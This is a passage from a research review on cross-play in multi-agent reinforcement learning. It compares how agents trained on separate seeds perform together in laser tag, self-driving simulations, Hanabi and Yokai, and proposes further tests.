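The comparison between Singh's program with and without the remedy is also uneven, because the collapse comes from a single run. If the ± 12.6 is the standard deviation across seeds, a result of 21.6% is more than four standard deviations below the average with the remedy. That would be very unusual for a run with the remedy, but we don't know how unusual it is without it. Perhaps nine runs out of ten would have been fine. Stopping at episode 8,000 would also have given 73.5%, almost as good as the average with the remedy.

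### The missing cross-play matrix

The first test needs no new training if Singh kept the earlier versions. The agent from episode 12,000 could play its own partner from episode 8,000. If it lost most of those games, it had become worse against skilled play as well as random play.

A full answer would need ten runs without the remedy to compare with the ten that have it. Singh's computer played about 35 episodes a minute, so the new runs would take about 57 hours. Matching every pink agent with every green agent from the 20 runs would give 400 pairs. With 200 games per pair, the number *ShuttleArena* uses, each win rate would be accurate to about 7 percentage points, and the games would take about 38 hours.

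Average win rates between agents from different runs wouldn't be enough, because one agent's loss is the other's gain. The matrix should also include opponents that neither agent trained against, such as a scripted player that always heads for the nearest unpainted tile. Agents saved at episode 8,000 would be useful too, as long as they played only agents from other runs.

If the agents trained without the remedy had become weak in general, their episode-12,000 versions would lose to most of these opponents. If they had mainly adapted to their partners, they would beat some unfamiliar opponents and lose to others of similar strength. If the remedy improved general skill, agents trained with it should beat agents trained without it in other runs, and do better against the scripted player.

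*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) shows why the direct games matter. It compared two training methods for a Chinese card game in ten matched pairs of runs. Agents trained with either method improved against a frozen older model, but neither method gained a lasting lead when the two played each other. Singh's remedy could likewise make agents much better against random play without giving them an advantage over agents trained without it.

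## Drivers and card players from separate seeds

Researchers have also run cross-play tests in non-competitive games. Simulated drivers each try to reach their own destination, while players of the card games Hanabi and Yokai share a single score. These tests can show whether agents from separate training runs work well together, but not whether one would beat the other. Drivers from different seeds did as well together as drivers from the same seed. In Hanabi, agents that played almost perfectly with their own partners scored about a tenth as much with partners they had not trained with.

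### Five seeds of drivers

The drivers come from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, which first trains a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston. The policy then improves through self-play on a map of another city, such as Singapore, where it controls every moving car. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, and gains nothing when another car fails.

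The researchers repeated the self-play stage with five seeds for each of three moves between cities. They tested all 25 pairings of seeds, using 48 saved versions in total. Success is the share of cars that get within two metres of their goal before a nine-second scene ends. Realism measures how closely the cars' movements match recorded human driving, which scores between 0.83 and 0.86.

The table shows the version with the highest same-seed success for each move, with standard deviations across pairings in brackets.

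| Move | Success, same seed | Success, different seeds | Realism, same seed | Realism, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 94.3% (± 1.1) | 94.3% (± 0.8) | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Singapore to Boston | 88.5% (± 3.9) | 88.2% (± 2.3) | 0.729 | 0.727 |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 86.2% (± 3.0) | 85.8% (± 2.0) | 0.719 | 0.720 |

Across all 48 versions, same-seed and cross-seed pairs differed by at most half a percentage point in average success and at most 0.002 in realism. These differences were always smaller than the standard deviation among same-seed pairs. For success, R₋ was never above 0.007.

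On the move to Boston, cross-seed pairs did very slightly worse than same-seed pairs in 12 of the 17 versions and never did better. But all 17 versions come from the same five runs, so this is much weaker evidence of a drop than 17 separate experiments would be.

The success rate could miss collisions between agents from separate seeds, because the simulator lets a car that hits another drive on and reach its goal. The realism score takes collisions into account, so a large increase in them would probably have affected it, but collision rates for cross-seed pairs would be a more direct test.

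### What could prevent private habits?

The researchers credit the starting policy, which had learned from human drivers. During self-play, the training program penalised changes that moved the agent too far from that policy. This setup may well have kept policies from different seeds similar, but the researchers didn't run cross-play without it.

The researchers trained five seeds in Singapore from scratch, with no human data and no penalty. These drivers reached their goals about 99% of the time but drove less like people, with realism of about 0.65 to 0.70 instead of 0.76. If the researchers saved these policies, they could test their explanation without new training by pairing the policies with each other.

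The map and the goals probably determined which side of the road the drivers used. Training cars start in a lane, facing along it, and their goals lie further along connected lanes, so a car that follows its lane is on the correct side without having to agree with other drivers. The starting policy can't explain the drivers' agreement, because a policy that had learned to keep right in Boston had to keep left in Singapore, and in the researchers' examples it learned to do so. Policies trained from scratch with different seeds would probably keep to the correct side too.

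An earlier experiment also suggests that drivers can be compatible without a human starting policy. For *Nocturne*, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train drivers from five seeds on scenes from real traffic. When drivers from one seed controlled half the cars in a scene and drivers from another controlled the rest, performance showed no apparent drop. But the drivers were poor, with only 71.7% reaching their goals and 20.3% colliding. They did worst where cars' paths crossed, and the researchers warned that a drop might appear once drivers became good enough to develop conventions for such situations.

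The drivers in the newer experiment are much better and still show no drop, but they started from the human policy. Neither experiment tested skilled drivers trained from scratch, which would be the most informative case.

The drivers may also have had little to negotiate, because each car in *Nocturne* had a target speed and heading as well as a target position. When the researchers removed the target speed, the collision rate rose to 29.3%, so it had probably helped cars avoid one another. They did not repeat the cross-play test without the target speed.

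Another possibility is that the cars rarely affected one another. In the newer experiment, the settings for generating training scenes imply an average of less than one moving car per kilometre of lane in each city. After self-play in Singapore, 7.7% of cars failed to reach their goals, but only 0.7% failed after a collision, and most of the other failures were timeouts. If cars seldom meet, habits specific to one training run have little effect on the score, which may also be why gathering and pathfinding showed almost no drop. Comparing same-seed and cross-seed pairs only in scenes where cars' paths cross would test this.

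Varied roads could discourage private habits too. Each seed trained on 25,600 scenes from 3,200 pieces of map, and a habit that depends on the shape of one junction helps little at the others. *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination* supports this idea, reporting that agents can learn to cooperate with new partners by training with a single partner across many environments. Those tasks were cooperative, however, and nobody has tested the explanation by training some of these drivers on only a few roads.

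### Driving among people

Drivers that are compatible across seeds may still be incompatible with people. The researchers tested this by using the learned policy to control one car while all the others followed recorded human routes. The policy succeeded less often than in self-play. They suggest that it had come to rely on conventions, such as merging on the assumption that another car would make room.

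But a recorded car can't brake or make room for anyone, even where the human driver would have, so even a driver with no private habits would do worse in this test. *CounterPlay* (2026) cites separate research that found self-play drivers developed conventions incompatible with human behaviour.

### Arbitrary signals in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and together try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give hints about colour or rank, but hints are limited, so partners do better if a hint also carries an extra meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from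 another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Either meaning works if both players use it. The rules favour neither, and Hanabi has no equivalent of the map that shows drivers which lane to use, so each run settles on a code by chance.

The remedy, Other-Play, relies on the fact that swapping the colours doesn't change the game. In each training game, the program relabels the colours at random, separately for each player. What one player sees as blue may be red to its partner, so the agents can't use a code that depends on particular colours and have to find a way to play that works under any labelling. This raised the average score between agents from separate runs from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged, at 23.93. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, which raised the score between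 runs to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

### Does a new seed make a run independent?

The 12 Hanabi agents differed in more than their seeds, because Hu and colleagues used four network designs with three seeds for each. They also tested an agent from an earlier project whose runs differed only in seed. It scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents from the other seeds, a far smaller drop than the 12 agents showed. This suggests that changing the network can matter more than changing the seed, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had picked this agent for its high cross-play score.

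The same agent did badly with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with it and averaged 9.15 points, compared with 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent. So a good score with agents from other seeds did not guarantee a good score with people.

The size of a drop also depends on how the agents trained. Forkel and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly PPO rewards varied actions. In the tests, each agent chose its most likely action, so the extra randomness affected only training.

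| Hanabi | Entropy coefficient | Training partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Two players | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Four players | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Four players | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

One setting almost eliminated the drop without any relabelling of colours, probably because a private code is unreliable when a partner often acts at random. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of training, every run reaches the same policy if the coefficient is high enough. Attributing a drop to the game alone, whether in Hanabi or laser tag, therefore requires checking that the drop persists under different settings.

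Agents trained with different coefficients worked well together only when both coefficients were high and close to each other. Runs of slightly different programs can therefore be as compatible as runs of the same program, or much less so.

Agents trained from separate seeds are a fair sample of what one training program produces. That is enough to measure how much its agents depend on their partners, but it doesn't represent all the players an agent might meet. The five drivers in each city are an even narrower sample because they share a starting policy, so pairing them can't reveal an unusual habit they all inherited from it. To look for such habits, one could train several starting policies on different recordings and pair drivers that came from different ones.

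### Twenty-two versions of a training program

In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether small changes to a program's code make its agents less compatible. They used Yokai, a game in which players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and reveals or places a hint. Players can also end the game early, which earns more points if the cards are correctly sorted but loses the game if not.

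The researchers made 22 versions of a program that trains agents with Other-Play. They changed details such as the type of network, its starting weights and whether the learning rate fell during training. They trained each version with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. They discarded 11 versions as too weak because the agents averaged less than 5 points with their own partners.

Among the 11 versions kept, agents from different seeds of the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (95% interval 4.75 to 4.94). The code changes therefore made no measurable difference.

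Agents still did worse with strangers than with their training partners. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) measured that drop in a two-player version with nine cards. Their Other-Play agents averaged 6.6 points with their own partners and 4.8 with agents from other seeds. Without Other-Play, the averages were 7.5 and 1.6. Changing the seed alone caused a drop, and the results of Wolski and colleagues suggest that changing the code as well would not have made it much larger.

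### How far the Yokai result reaches

Wolski and colleagues point out that they tested only one game, one learning algorithm and one method of improving coordination. The code changes were small, and one team chose them all. Separate teams might interpret the same description of Other-Play differently, especially when deciding which features of the game are interchangeable.

The choice of which symmetries to randomise matters a great deal in Yokai, where rotating the board and swapping the colours both leave the game unchanged. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues randomised only the colours, agents averaged 7.6 points with their own partners but 2.1 with strangers. When they randomised only the rotation, agents averaged 4.8 with strangers, the same as when they randomised both. Without random rotation, agents may agree privately on where to gather the cards, and relabelling only the colours, as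 the Hanabi method does, doesn't prevent this.

Even a full list of such symmetries may not be enough. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Other-Play can have several equally good but incompatible solutions, and that it doesn't reliably choose the same one each time.

Discarding weak versions also narrowed the test to networks with memory, because the simpler networks without it had not learned to play well. Excluding them might have affected the results, since in Hanabi, networks without memory needed a much higher entropy coefficient before agents from separate runs became compatible.

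The result is even weaker evidence about competitive games. Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary differences between runs, so its agents may be unusually insensitive to changes in code. Most of the competitive agents were trained without a similar method, and competitors don't need to agree on what a signal means.

A competitive version of the study could train laser tag agents with several algorithms, using several seeds for each, and record each player's tags separately. Each agent would play the opponent it trained with, agents from other seeds of the same algorithm, and agents trained with other algorithms. If agents did worse against those trained with other algorithms than differences in strength could explain, tests between seeds alone would underestimate how much agents depend on familiar opponents.
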